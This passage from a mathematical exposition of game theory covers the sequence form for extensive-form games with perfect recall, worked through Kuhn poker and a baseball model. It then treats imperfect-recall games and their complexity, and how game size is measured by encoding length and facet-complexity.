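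As Savani and von Stengel point out, the two conversions together prove the theorem of Kuhn (1953) from the first section. Computing x from any mixed strategy and then dividing gives a behaviour strategy with the same x. A player's strategy affects the probability of reaching a terminal position only through x, so the two strategies reach each terminal position with the same probability, whatever the other players do.

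Every sequence-form strategy also comes from some mixed strategy. Before the game starts, the player can draw an action independently for each information set, using the behaviour probabilities, and then follow the resulting plan. If all coordinates of x are positive, the probability of a plan is the product, over all the player's information sets I, of x(σ_I a) / x(σ_I), where a is the action the plan fixes at I (Hou, 2026, *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*).

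Usually many mixed strategies share the same x, and some of them use few plans. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 vertices. A player in Kuhn poker can therefore replace any mix of the 64 plans with an equivalent mix of at most seven. Koller and Megiddo used such small mixes to speed up algorithms in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996). They started by observing that a small set of realization weights, the numbers x(σ), describes everything observable about a mixed strategy in play.

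### Vertices and reduced plans

A reduced plan specifies actions only at the information sets that its own earlier actions leave reachable. The vertices of the sequence-form polytope are exactly the reduced plans, written as vectors with a 1 for each sequence the plan follows and a 0 for every other.

The vertices of the polytope are exactly the vectors of zeros and ones that satisfy the constraints. In such a vector, if x(σ_I) = 1, the flow equation puts a 1 on exactly one action at I, and if x(σ_I) = 0, it puts a 0 on all of them. Each vector therefore describes one reduced plan, and different reduced plans have different vectors. No sequence has a larger value than the one it extends, so all coordinates in the polytope lie between 0 and 1. The average of two different points then has some coordinate strictly between 0 and 1, so every vector of zeros and ones in the polytope is a vertex.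 There are no other vertices, because every sequence-form strategy comes from a mixed strategy and is therefore a weighted average of the vectors of plans.

For player 1 in Kuhn poker, each card has three final sequences, bet, check–fold and check–call, whose values are nonnegative and add up to 1. The possible values for each card form a triangle, and the whole polytope is a product of three triangles with 3³ = 27 vertices. These are the 27 plans Kuhn counted in 1950. Player 2 has a pair of probabilities adding up to 1 at each of six information sets, so player 2's polytope is a six-dimensional cube with 64 vertices. None of player 2's instructions is superfluous, because player 2 has no earlier moves that could rule one out.

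The fact that all vertices consist of zeros and ones also matters for algorithms. In *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles*, Chakrabarti, Farina and Kroer (2023) study methods that access a polytope only through best replies. These methods progress slowly when a geometric quantity called the facial distance is small. They proved that for a polytope given by equations and x ≥ 0 in n coordinates, the facial distance is at least γ/√n, where γ is the smallest nonzero coordinate of any vertex. For the sequence form γ is 1, so the bound for a player with n sequences is 1/√n, which shrinks slowly as the game grows.

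### Payoffs as a sum over terminal positions

The path to a terminal position z consists of actions by the players and by chance. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of all these actions. If we group the factors by who moves, each player p contributes xₚ(σₚ(z)), where σₚ(z) is the list of p's actions on the way to z. With p_c(z) for the product of the chance probabilities, player i's expected payoff is

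uᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_z p_c(z) · uᵢ(z) · x₁(σ₁(z)) · x₂(σ₂(z)) ⋯ xₙ(σₙ(z)).

Each term contains exactly one coordinate from each player's vector, so the sum is multilinear, and it has at most one term per terminal position. Since the strategy sets are polytopes, every game tree with perfect recall is therefore a polyhedral game. Its corner game is the payoff table of reduced plans. The correspondence between Nash equilibria of a polyhedral game and those of its corner game thus applies to these trees, and Hou also proves this directly.

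With two players, the coefficients fit into a matrix with one row for each of player 1's sequences and one column for each of player 2's. In Kuhn poker, player 1 holds the queen and player 2 the jack with probability 1/6, and this deal fills in five entries:

| | check after a check | bet after a check | fold after a bet | call after a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **bet** | | | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| **check** | 1/6 | | | |
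| **check–fold** | | −1/6 | | |
| **check–call** | | 2/6 | | |

The empty cells are zero because no hand ends with that pair of sequences. If player 2 with the jack always bets after a check and folds to a bet, only the two middle columns count, and this deal contributes (x(bet) + 2x(check–call) − x(check–fold))/6 to player 1's payoff. Multiplying the formula that contains the product bc by the probability of the deal gives the same quantity, but this expression is linear in x.

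Each of the six deals fills in five entries, so the 13 × 13 matrix has 30 nonzero entries out of 169. The first section worked out one cell of the 64 × 64 table. In sequence form, player 1's plan for that cell is a vector with six ones, for ∅, the king's bet, the queen's check and check–call, and the jack's check and check–fold. Player 2's plan, which bets or calls only with the king, has seven ones. These sequences form 42 pairs, six of which have a nonzero entry, one for each deal. The entries add up to −1/6, as before.

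### Why sequences are fewer than plans

The number of a player's plans is the product of the numbers of actions at the player's information sets, while the number of sequences is the sum of these numbers plus 1. In an example of von Stengel's, player 2 picks one of k moves, and player 1 sees the move and answers left or right. The tree has 3k + 1 nodes. Player 1 has k information sets and 2ᵏ plans, because the answers to different moves can be combined freely, but only 2k + 1 sequences. For k = 30, this means 91 nodes, 61 sequences and more than a billion plans. Player 1's polytope is a k-dimensional cube.

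In this game, player 1's information sets are parallel, meaning that any single play reaches at most one of them. A plan must still specify a move at every one, whereas a sequence never has to combine moves from information sets that cannot be reached in the same play.

Leaving out irrelevant instructions helps much less. Let N(σ) be the number of ways to complete a reduced plan once the player has made the moves in σ. If no further information set can follow, N(σ) = 1. Otherwise, each information set I to which σ leads contributes the sum of N(σa) over the actions a at I, and N(σ) is the product of these sums. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, N(bet) = 1 and N(check) = 2 for each card, and ∅ leads to three information sets, so N(∅) = (1 + 2)³ = 27. The counts multiply only where a sequence leads to more than one information set, which happens whenever the player learns something between moves.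 Von Stengel gives a family of trees, with a bounded number of moves at each node, in which the number of reduced plans is exponential in roughly the square root of the number of nodes.

If a player learns nothing that matters between moves, the sequence form saves little. Suppose two players take turns, and whoever has the move can stop the game or let it continue. A player with k turns has 2ᵏ plans, but a reduced plan only has to say at which turn to stop, if at all, and there are k + 1 of those. The player has 2k + 1 sequences, so the list of reduced plans is actually the shorter one. Here are the counts for this player with 26 turns, next to those for poker:

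| Player | Information sets | Plans | Reduced plans | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kuhn poker, player 1** | 6 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| **Kuhn poker, player 2** | 6 | 64 | 64 | 13 |
| **13 cards, player 1** | 26 | 67,108,864 | 1,594,323 | 53 |
| **13 cards, player 2** | 26 | 67,108,864 | 67,108,864 | 53 |
| **Stop or continue** | 26 | 67,108,864 | 27 | 53 |

For 13-card poker, the sequence-form payoff matrix has 53 × 53 = 2,809 cells, compared with 4.5 quadrillion in the full table. The sequence-form matrix has 780 nonzero cells, one for each terminal position.

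Both situations can occur in the same game. In one of Savani and von Stengel's examples, player 1 has four opening moves, one of which leads to a second choice. Player 2 sees player 1's moves, but player 1 never sees player 2's. Player 1 has five reduced plans, which coincide with the five sequences that end a course of play, so specifying a strategy takes four independent numbers in either form. Player 2 has three choices after one of player 1's moves and two choices after each of two others, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 reduced plans. A mixed strategy over these plans takes 11 independent numbers, while a sequence-form strategy takes four.

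### Who found the sequence form

Two-player games on polytopes of the form Fx = f, x ≥ 0 are older than the sequence form. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, traces them to Charnes, who studied the zero-sum case in 1953, three years before Wolfe's paper on polyhedral games. He credits Romanovskii (1962), Selten (1988), Koller and Megiddo (1992) and himself (1996) with independently discovering the idea of using sequences instead of plans.

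Koller and Megiddo (1992) gave an algorithm that finds an optimal behaviour strategy for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, proposed the sequence form, a general description of a game that can be used much like the normal form but has linear instead of exponential size. In the same year, Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel extended the approach to two-player non-zero-sum games. Farina and colleagues cite that work for the proof that the vectors induced by mixed strategies form exactly the polytope Fx = f, x ≥ 0.

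In *Computing Normal Form Perfect Equilibria for Extensive Two-Person Games*, von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman ran computational experiments comparing the sequence form with the table of reduced plans. Only the sequence form remained workable for larger games.

### A pitcher against a batter

Ferrando and Kohn's 2026 model of baseball shows the sizes involved in a modern application. In a plate appearance, a pitcher throws to a batter, who decides whether to swing without knowing which type of pitch is coming. The result is then random, with probabilities that Ferrando and Kohn estimated from Major League tracking data for April 2024. A ball in play ends the appearance. Any other pitch counts as a ball or a strike, and the batter walks after enough balls or is out after enough strikes. The payoff is the change in the batting side's expected runs, so the game is zero-sum.

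The version that Ferrando and Kohn solved in sequence form limits the pitcher to three types of pitch and ends the appearance after three balls or two strikes, so there are at most four pitches. If every result can follow every pitch, the pitcher has 1 decision node at the first pitch, 12 at the second, 108 at the third and 648 at the fourth, or 769 in total. Each node is its own information set because the pitcher knows everything that has happened. The batter also has 769 information sets, each with one node for each of the three possible pitches.

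| | Pitcher | Batter |
|---|---|---|
| **Plans** | 3⁷⁶⁹ (367 digits) | 2⁷⁶⁹ (232 digits) |
| **Reduced plans** | 3⁴¹ (20 digits) | 2¹¹⁵ (35 digits) |
| **Sequences** | 2,308 | 1,539 |

Most of the plans differ only in instructions that can never matter, so the number of reduced plans is the fairer comparison, but even these are far too many to list. The sequence-form matrix has about 3.6 million cells, of which only 4,614 can be nonzero. There are fewer of these cells than terminal positions (31,530) because between five and seven results can end the appearance after a given history, pitch and response by the batter. These terminal positions have the same pair of sequences, so their payoffs, weighted by the chance probabilities, add up to a single entry.

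The sequence form grows with the game tree. With all eight types of pitch and baseball's usual limits of four balls and three strikes, each player would have about 11.2 million information sets, and the pitcher about 89 million sequences. In Ferrando and Kohn's model, the result of a pitch depends only on that pitch and the batter's response, so all histories with the same count of balls and strikes have the same continuation. They found that solving one 8 × 2 payoff table for each of the twelve counts, starting from the last possible pitch, gives an equilibrium of the whole game. The sequence form has separate variables for each history, even when the continuations are identical.

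## Why the sequence form needs perfect recall

The flow equation at an information set I has x(σ_I) on its right-hand side, where σ_I is the sequence leading to I. Without perfect recall, nodes in I can have different sequences, so the equation has no single right-hand side.

### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example of a forgetful player is in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver on a highway has to take the second exit to get home, which gives a payoff of 4. Taking the first exit gives 0, and driving past both gives 1. The driver cannot tell the intersections apart or remember having passed one. The tree therefore has two decision nodes in one information set, and one of them lies on the path to the other. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness.

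The driver has two pure plans: "exit", which pays 0, and "continue", which pays 1. Drawing one of them at random in the bar pays at most 1. A driver who instead continues with probability p at each intersection, independently, gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The expected payoff is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

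This payoff is quadratic in the driver's own strategy. The point p = 1/2 lies halfway between the two plans, but it pays 1.25, while the average of the plans' payoffs is 0.5. The game is therefore not polyhedral with p as the strategy. It is still not polyhedral if each product gets its own variable, as in the sequence form. Let a = 1 − p, b = p(1 − p) and c = p² be the probabilities of the three outcomes. The payoff 4b + c is linear in these variables, but b = a(1 − a), so the possible points form an arc of a parabola instead of a polytope.

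More visits to the same information set make the expected payoff a polynomial of higher degree. In *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen describe a player who goes left or right three times and cannot tell the three occasions apart. The payoff is −2 for three lefts, −1 for three rights, and 0 otherwise. If p is the probability of going left, the expected payoff is −2p³ − (1 − p)³, and the best p is √2 − 1. This number is irrational, so no finite string of digits gives it exactly. By contrast, a linear function with rational coefficients always has a rational maximizer on a polytope defined by rational inequalities.

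Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in whether the driver should stick to the plan. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so a driver at an intersection can reasonably believe that it is the first with probability 0.6. If the driver could now choose a new p for this and any later intersection, the best choice would be 1/3. Piccione and Rubinstein called this conflict a paradox. Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations when planning and when at an intersection differ but are not inconsistent. If the driver can change only the present choice and expects to follow the plan at the other intersection, exiting has an expected payoff of 0.4 · 4 = 1.6 and continuing has an expected payoff of 0.6 · (4/3 + 2/3) + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

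### Forgetting an earlier move

Absentmindedness is an extreme case. Suppose a player chooses L or R, forgets the choice, and then chooses l or r, knowing that this is the second move. If p is the probability of L and q the probability of l, the four outcomes have these probabilities:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | pq | p(1 − q) |
| **R** | (1 − p)q | (1 − p)(1 − q) |

The product of the two diagonal entries always equals the product of the other two, so the reachable points form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron of probability distributions over four outcomes. The surface is not convex, because it contains the plans Ll and Rr but not their even mix, for which the diagonal product is 1/4 and the other product is 0. The player can achieve this mix only by tossing a coin before the first move and then following the chosen plan, so Kuhn's theorem fails.

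Without convexity, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again when kicking. The shot succeeds only if the two choices agree and the goalkeeper jumps the other way. Suppose a goal is worth 1 to the shooter and −1 to the goalkeeper, and any other outcome is worth 0 to both.

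If the shooter picks left with probabilities p and q at the two moves, left shots have probability pq and right shots (1 − p)(1 − q). Unless these are equal, the goalkeeper's best response is to jump towards the likelier side, and the shooter would then do better by always shooting to the other side. If they are equal, then p + q = 1 and the shooter scores with probability at most p(1 − p) ≤ 1/4. But against any goalkeeper strategy, at least one of the plans "left twice" and "right twice" scores with probability at least 1/2. The game therefore has no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. It does have one in mixed strategies, where the shooter tosses a fair coin to choose between these two plans and the goalkeeper tosses another to choose a side.

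In the two-move example, mixed strategies fill the whole tetrahedron, as they would for a player who remembered the first move. A player who follows a plan drawn in advance can work out the forgotten move from it, but cannot use it to recover forgotten information about chance or other players.

In every game tree, with or without perfect recall, a player's mixed strategies form a polytope. A strategy can be written as a vector with one coordinate x(z) for each terminal position z, equal to the probability that the player's plan includes all of the player's own moves on the path to z. Pure plans are then vectors of zeros and ones, mixed strategies form the convex hull of these vectors, and expected payoffs are multilinear. A tree without perfect recall is therefore still a polyhedral game, but *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang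 and colleagues, 2026) points out that the flow equations no longer describe the strategy set. Other inequalities do, but there may be far too many of them.

### Satisfiability as a game for one forgetful player

A problem called 3SAT shows how hard optimizing over this polytope can be. Its input is a formula made of clauses, such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C).

In 3SAT, each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. This problem is NP-hard.

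From a formula with m clauses, construct the following game for one player:

1. Chance picks a clause, each with probability 1/m, and the player sees it.
2. The player names one of the three variables in the clause.
3. The player forgets the clause, remembers only the variable, and sets it to true or false.
4. The player wins 1 if this value makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

The tree has 1 + m + 3m + 6m = 10m + 1 nodes. At step 3, each variable has one information set, which contains a node for every clause in which the variable occurs. A player who remembered the clause could set A to true for the first clause above and to false for the second, and would win with any formula. A player who forgets the clause and follows a pure plan has to give A the same value in both clauses.

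If the formula is satisfiable, the player can guarantee a win. The player fixes a satisfying assignment in advance, names a variable in each clause whose value makes that clause true, and then gives the variable that value.

Conversely, suppose some mixed strategy wins for certain. Then every pure plan it uses with positive probability also wins for certain. Any such plan's choices at step 3 assign one value to each variable, and since the plan wins whichever clause chance picks, this assignment makes every clause true. The same argument covers behaviour strategies, because the player never visits an information set twice and could draw all the choices in advance.

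A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the player's best payoff would thus decide 3SAT, so computing that payoff is NP-hard. Deciding whether the player can get at least a given payoff is in NP, because some pure plan is optimal and its payoff can be computed in polynomial time.

The result goes back to Koller and Megiddo (1992), who proved it for two-player zero-sum games, even those without chance moves. In the game above, an opponent can pick the clause instead of chance, because a player who is certain to win does so whichever clause is picked. Approximating the best payoff is also hard. In the one-player game, that payoff is the largest share of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy, and Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note that distinguishing a best payoff of 1 from one of at most 1 − ε is NP-hard for any constant ε below 1/8.

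Hansen and colleagues showed that finding the best behaviour strategy is NP-hard even in games without chance or an opponent. In their construction, the player first makes a series of left-or-right choices in a single information set. The player does best by tossing a fair coin for each choice, which amounts to drawing a random clause. The best pure plan in such games is still easy to find by checking the terminal positions one by one.

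### Teams as forgetful players

Two players with perfect recall can face the same difficulty if they cannot communicate with each other. Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, studied games in which all players receive the same payoff. In their version of the 3SAT argument, chance picks a clause and one of its three literals (variables or negated variables). Player 1 sees only the literal's variable and sets it to true or false. Player 2 sees only the clause and names one of its literals. Both get 3 if player 2 names the literal that chance picked and player 1's value makes it true, and 0 otherwise.

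For each clause, player 2 names the right literal in one case out of three, so the expected payoff is at most 1. It equals 1 exactly when player 1's assignment satisfies the formula and player 2 always names a true literal. Each player moves only once, so both have perfect recall and a sequence-form polytope with a short description. The payoff is linear in each player's strategy separately, but maximizing it over both strategies together is NP-hard.

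Carminati and colleagues merge all members of a team into one coordinator, who has all their information sets but forgets what one member knew when another has to move. A pure plan for the coordinator consists of one plan per member. A mixed strategy corresponds to members drawing their plans jointly before play, and a behaviour strategy corresponds to members randomizing independently. A forgetful player can also be turned into a team by assigning each of the player's information sets to a separate member. In 1957, John Isbell had interpreted forgetful players as organizations with many agents.

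A team can do better when its members randomize jointly. In an example by Carminati and colleagues, chance picks a bit, and one team member sees it and publicly announces a bit. A teammate and an opponent then guess the original bit, and the team wins if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong. If the teammates randomize independently, they win with probability at most 1/4. If they secretly toss a coin beforehand to decide whether the announcement will be true, the teammate always guesses correctly and the opponent learns nothing, so the team wins with probability 1/2.

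### Easier and harder solution concepts

Because the best strategy is hard to find, researchers have also studied weaker requirements. In a CDT equilibrium (after causal decision theory), a player cannot gain by changing the action on a single visit to an information set, as in the second calculation for the driver. In an EDT equilibrium (after evidential decision theory), a player cannot gain by changing the behaviour on every visit to one information set. Either kind of equilibrium can have a much lower payoff than the best strategy. Suppose that in the two-move game Ll has payoff 1, Rr has payoff 2 and mismatches have payoff 0. Then Ll is an equilibrium of both kinds, because changing only one of the two moves leads to a mismatch.

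*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) showed that CDT equilibria are the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for maximizing the payoff polynomial. The table below lists the complexity of several problems. PLS is a class of search problems where the goal is to find a solution that no small change improves, and CLS is the overlap of PLS and PPAD. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems solvable in polynomial time given a solver for NP problems. Σ₂ᴾ, which is probably larger, contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes an easy test?"

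| Players | Problem | Complete for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One** | Find a CDT equilibrium | CLS | Tewolde and colleagues, 2023 |
| **One** | Find an EDT equilibrium | PLS | Tewolde and colleagues, 2024 |
| **Several** | Find a CDT equilibrium | PPAD | Tewolde and colleagues, 2024 |
| **Several** | Decide whether an EDT equilibrium exists | Σ₂ᴾ | Tewolde and colleagues, 2024 |
| **Several** | Decide whether a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies exists | Σ₂ᴾ | Tewolde and colleagues, 2024 |
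| **Two, zero-sum** | Find a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies | Δ₂ᴾ | Carminati and colleagues, 2026 |
| **Two, zero-sum** | Find the behaviour strategy with the best guaranteed payoff | Σ₂ᴾ | Carminati and colleagues, 2026 |

The first five results allow a small error because exact solutions may be irrational. The PLS result holds when the number of actions at each information set is bounded, and the results of Carminati and colleagues apply only to games without absentmindedness.

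Optimal strategies are also harder to compute than CDT equilibria in practice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested algorithms on 61 one-player problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for a global optimum, converged only on tiny instances, while gradient descent, which searches for CDT equilibria, handled much larger ones. Regret matching, a method from zero-sum games, was often orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent.

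### Short trees with long polytopes

The 3SAT game has only 10m + 1 nodes, and its payoffs are 0 and 1. If an algorithm could list the inequalities of the player's mixed-strategy polytope in polynomial time, solving a linear program over them would give the best payoff and decide 3SAT, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

Computing the inequalities in advance would not avoid the problem. The polytope doesn't depend on the payoffs, so a single tree works for all formulas with n variables. Chance picks from all possible clauses with three different variables, and the player wins only if the clause occurs in the formula and the chosen value makes it true. For n = 10, there are 960 possible clauses and the tree has 9,601 nodes. If these polytopes had descriptions of polynomial length, one could store a description for each n and use a linear program of polynomial size to decide whether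 any formula with n variables is satisfiable. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible too.

Chu and Halpern's problem is trivial when the game is given as a payoff table, because the best joint strategy is the cell with the largest entry, but the table may be exponentially long.

The required length of the description depends on how much the player forgets. Carminati and colleagues represent mixed strategies as flows through a network that may be larger than the tree. For a tree with N nodes and at most b actions at each, the network's size is at most a constant times N(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where k measures how much information the player can forget or, for a team, how unevenly the members share it. With two actions per node, the factor (b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ is 9 for k = 1 and 177,147 for k = 10.

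## What encoding length measures and why game size is stated in it

A computer stores a game tree, a payoff table or a list of inequalities as a string of bits. The length of that string is the object's encoding length, which complexity theorists use to measure the size of any algorithm's input.

### Counting the bits

For a whole number k, the usual formula is

size(k) = 1 + ⌈log₂(|k| + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. One bit records the sign and the rest are binary digits. The number 5, which is 101 in binary, takes 4 bits, and a million takes 21. A fraction p/q takes size(p) + size(q) bits, so 1/6 takes 2 + 4 = 6. For a vector, a matrix or an inequality, one adds up the sizes of all the numbers in it. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, use these definitions, which they take from Grötschel,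 Lovász and Schrijver.

The two-by-two game from the first section has the payoffs 5, 2, 3, 1, 6, 3, 4 and 4. They take 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 27 bits. Each player's polytope is a line segment, and its inequalities take 20 bits:

| Inequality | Numbers to write | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 4 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | 0, −1, 0 | 4 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 6 |
| −x₁ − x₂ ≤ −1 | −1, −1, −1 | 6 |

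This game therefore has an encoding length of 27 + 20 + 20 = 67 bits as a polyhedral game. A real file would also need separators and the numbers of players and strategies, but these don't affect whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time. Writing the numbers in decimal doesn't affect this either, but using tally marks would make a difference, because a payoff of a million would take a million marks instead of 21 bits.

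Farina and Pipis use "size of the game" to mean "the encoding length of the game". They add that this length is usually much smaller than the full utility function, and give game trees as an example.

Kuhn poker illustrates the difference. One workable format numbers the nodes of the tree and records, for each node except the root, its parent and the action that leads to it. It also records the information set of each decision node, the player who moves at each information set, the chance probabilities and player 1's payoffs. These are the bits for the three-card game and for the version with 13 cards:

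| | 3 cards | 13 cards |
|---|---|---|
| **Parents** | 324 | 15,444 |
| **Players' actions** | 48 | 1,248 |
| **Information sets and who moves there** | 108 | 3,796 |
| **Chance probabilities** | 36 | 1,716 |
| **Payoffs** | 72 | 1,872 |
| **Total** | 588 | 24,076 |

The 13-card tree fits in about 3 kilobytes. The payoff table of the same game has 2⁵² cells, each holding a fraction that takes at least 3 bits, so the table would fill about 1.7 million gigabytes.

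### The case for measuring games in bits

The argument for this convention has three premises:

1. Complexity theory judges an algorithm's running time against the length of its input.
2. The same game can have descriptions whose lengths differ exponentially.
3. Writing down an answer takes at least one step per bit, so a polynomial-time algorithm can only output answers of polynomial length.

"Polynomial in the size of the game" has a definite meaning only once we know the game's format and count the bits needed to write the game in it. An exact polynomial-time algorithm can exist only if some exact answer has a length polynomial in that number of bits.

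Suppose 50 people sit around a table. Each has two strategies and a payoff that depends only on their own choice and those of their two neighbours. Eight numbers describe each person's payoffs, so 400 numbers describe the game, but the full payoff table has 50 · 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 56 quadrillion.

An algorithm can look for a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies by trying all 2⁵⁰ profiles and checking whether any of the 50 people would rather switch in each one. This takes at most 50 · 2⁵⁰ comparisons, as many as there are numbers in the table. Brute force therefore runs in time linear in the size of the table, but exponential in the length of the 400-number description of the game. A faster method exists for people in a circle, but for general networks in which each player has few neighbours, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved in 2005 that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

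Other measures of size have been less useful. Counting pure plans, or cells of the payoff table, makes any algorithm that lists them all look efficient. The number of coordinates in the players' strategy vectors can greatly understate a game's size. Fifty players with two strategies each have only 100 coordinates in total, but if their payoffs follow no pattern, the game has no description much shorter than the full table, and an algorithm could not read the payoffs in time polynomial in the number of coordinates.

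The number of terminal positions is a better measure for game trees. If every node where play continues has at least two branches, the total number of nodes is less than twice the number of terminal positions. Kuhn poker, for example, has 55 nodes, of which 30 are terminal. But this count leaves out the digits in the payoffs and chance probabilities, and it does not apply to games without a tree, such as the route-choice game described earlier.

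The size of a game depends on the format the modeller picks, so in practice researchers state the format as part of the theorem. One could try to avoid the choice by using the length of the shortest description, but no algorithm can compute that length for every game. Most small changes of format affect the size only polynomially, so a few broad kinds of format cover most of the literature: tables, trees, lists of inequalities, networks and circuits.

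An algorithm is more useful if it works with a short description of the game, while a hardness result is stronger if it holds even for a long, explicit one, because a longer description allows an algorithm more time on the same game. Anagnostides and colleagues follow this pattern. In their hardness theorem for multilinear games, N is the binary encoding length of the game's description, and explicit inequalities with rational coefficients describe the polytopes. Their algorithms need only a separation oracle, a procedure that determines whether a point lies in the polytope and, if it doesn't, returns an inequality that every point in the polytope satisfies and the given point violates.

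### Facet-complexity and the length of a vertex

An algorithm with a separation oracle never has to read the full list of inequalities, so the right measure of the polytope is facet-complexity, which depends on the length of single inequalities rather than the length of the list. A polytope has facet-complexity φ if some system of inequalities, each taking at most φ bits, describes it. The line segment in the table above has facet-complexity 6, and the sequence-form polytopes of Kuhn poker have facet-complexity 17. Their longest constraints are the flow equations, which have three coefficients of 1 or −1, ten zero coefficients and a zero on the right-hand side.

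The cube, which has few inequalities and many vertices, has a counterpart called the cross-polytope. In d dimensions, the cross-polytope consists of all points with |x₁| + … + |x_d| ≤ 1. Its vertices are the 2d points that have one coordinate equal to 1 or −1 and all others equal to 0. To describe it without absolute values, one needs an inequality ±x₁ ± x₂ ± … ± x_d ≤ 1 for each of the 2ᵈ combinations of signs. It could be the strategy set of a trader who must buy or sell one unit of exactly one of d shares and may randomize. Here are the two polytopes for d = 30:

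| | Cube | Cross-polytope |
|---|---|---|
| **Inequalities** | 60 | 1,073,741,824 |
| **Vertices** | 1,073,741,824 | 60 |
| **Longest inequality** | 33 bits | 62 bits |
| **All inequalities** | 1,950 bits | 67 billion bits |
| **All vertices** | 48 billion bits | 1,860 bits |

The cube and the cross-polytope both have low facet-complexity and a fast separation oracle. For the cube, the oracle checks each coordinate. For the cross-polytope, it adds up the absolute values of the coordinates and, if the sum exceeds 1, returns the inequality whose signs match those of the point. In three dimensions, the point (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) has the sum 1.2 and violates x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1. The oracle finds this inequality without checking the other seven.

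Facet-complexity also limits how many digits a vertex can have. Lemma 6.2.4 of Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver, which Farina and Pipis use, implies that if a polytope in n dimensions has facet-complexity φ, each of its vertices takes at most 4n²φ bits. The proof has four steps:

1. At a vertex, n independent inequalities from the system hold as equations, so the vertex is the only solution of n linear equations in n unknowns.
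2. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of the solution is a quotient of two determinants, whose entries come from the equations.
3. A determinant takes at most twice as many bits as the matrix it comes from. The matrix has n rows of at most φ bits each, so each determinant takes at most 2nφ bits.
4. A quotient of two such determinants takes at most 4nφ bits, and the vertex has n coordinates.

For example, the equations 3x + 5y = 1 and 2x + 7y = 1 take 9 bits each. Their determinant is 3 · 7 − 5 · 2 = 11, and the solution, x = 2/11 and y = 1/11, takes 15 bits, well under the bound of 4 · 2² · 9 = 144. The bound is crude but polynomial. Conversely, the same lemma shows that if no vertex takes more than ν bits, the facet-complexity is at most 3n²ν. Neither bound limits the number of vertices or inequalities, as the cube and the cross-polytope show.

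This lemma guarantees that linear programs have short exact solutions, because some vertex is optimal and every vertex has a polynomial number of bits. The lemma also explains why the running time of the ellipsoid method, the algorithm behind Khachiyan's theorem of 1979, can depend on facet-complexity instead of the number of inequalities. The method starts with a ball that must contain the polytope and queries the separation oracle at the centre. If the centre lies outside the polytope, the oracle's inequality cuts off at least half of the ball, and the method encloses the rest in an ellipsoid of smaller volume. It then repeats this with the centre of the ellipsoid.

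Because the vertices' coordinates have few digits, a starting ball of radius 2^(4n²φ) is large enough to contain the polytope. If the polytope has full dimension, it contains a ball of radius 2^(−7n³φ), so an ellipsoid with less volume than this ball cannot contain the polytope. Each step shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by at least a factor that depends only on n. The number of steps is therefore proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two balls' volumes, and this logarithm is polynomial in n and φ. Farina and Pipis use a version that also works for polytopes without full dimension, such as those of the sequence form.

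### Why the digits count

Multiplying all payoffs of a game by 1,000 doesn't change its equilibria, but it increases the encoding length of the two-by-two game's payoffs from 27 bits to 103. It may therefore seem better to count payoffs rather than their digits, and to treat each addition, multiplication or comparison as one step.

Counting each arithmetic operation as one step can hide how much work a computer does. If we start with 2 and square repeatedly, 40 times in all, we get 2 to the power 2⁴⁰, which has more than a trillion binary digits. The calculation takes only 40 steps by this count, but a computer would need over 100 gigabytes just to store the result. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor has the opposite problem. It runs in polynomial time if we count bits, but it always receives two numbers, and the number of divisions it makes can grow with their digits, so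 no polynomial in the number of inputs can bound its steps.

Converting a game tree to sequence form cannot produce a number as long as the one from repeated squaring. Each coefficient in the sequence form is a payoff multiplied by the chance probabilities on the path to it. The tree lists all these factors, and their product takes at most as many bits as the factors together. If several terminal positions contribute to the same coefficient, adding their products at most doubles the total number of bits. The sequence form is therefore small in bits as well as in number of entries.

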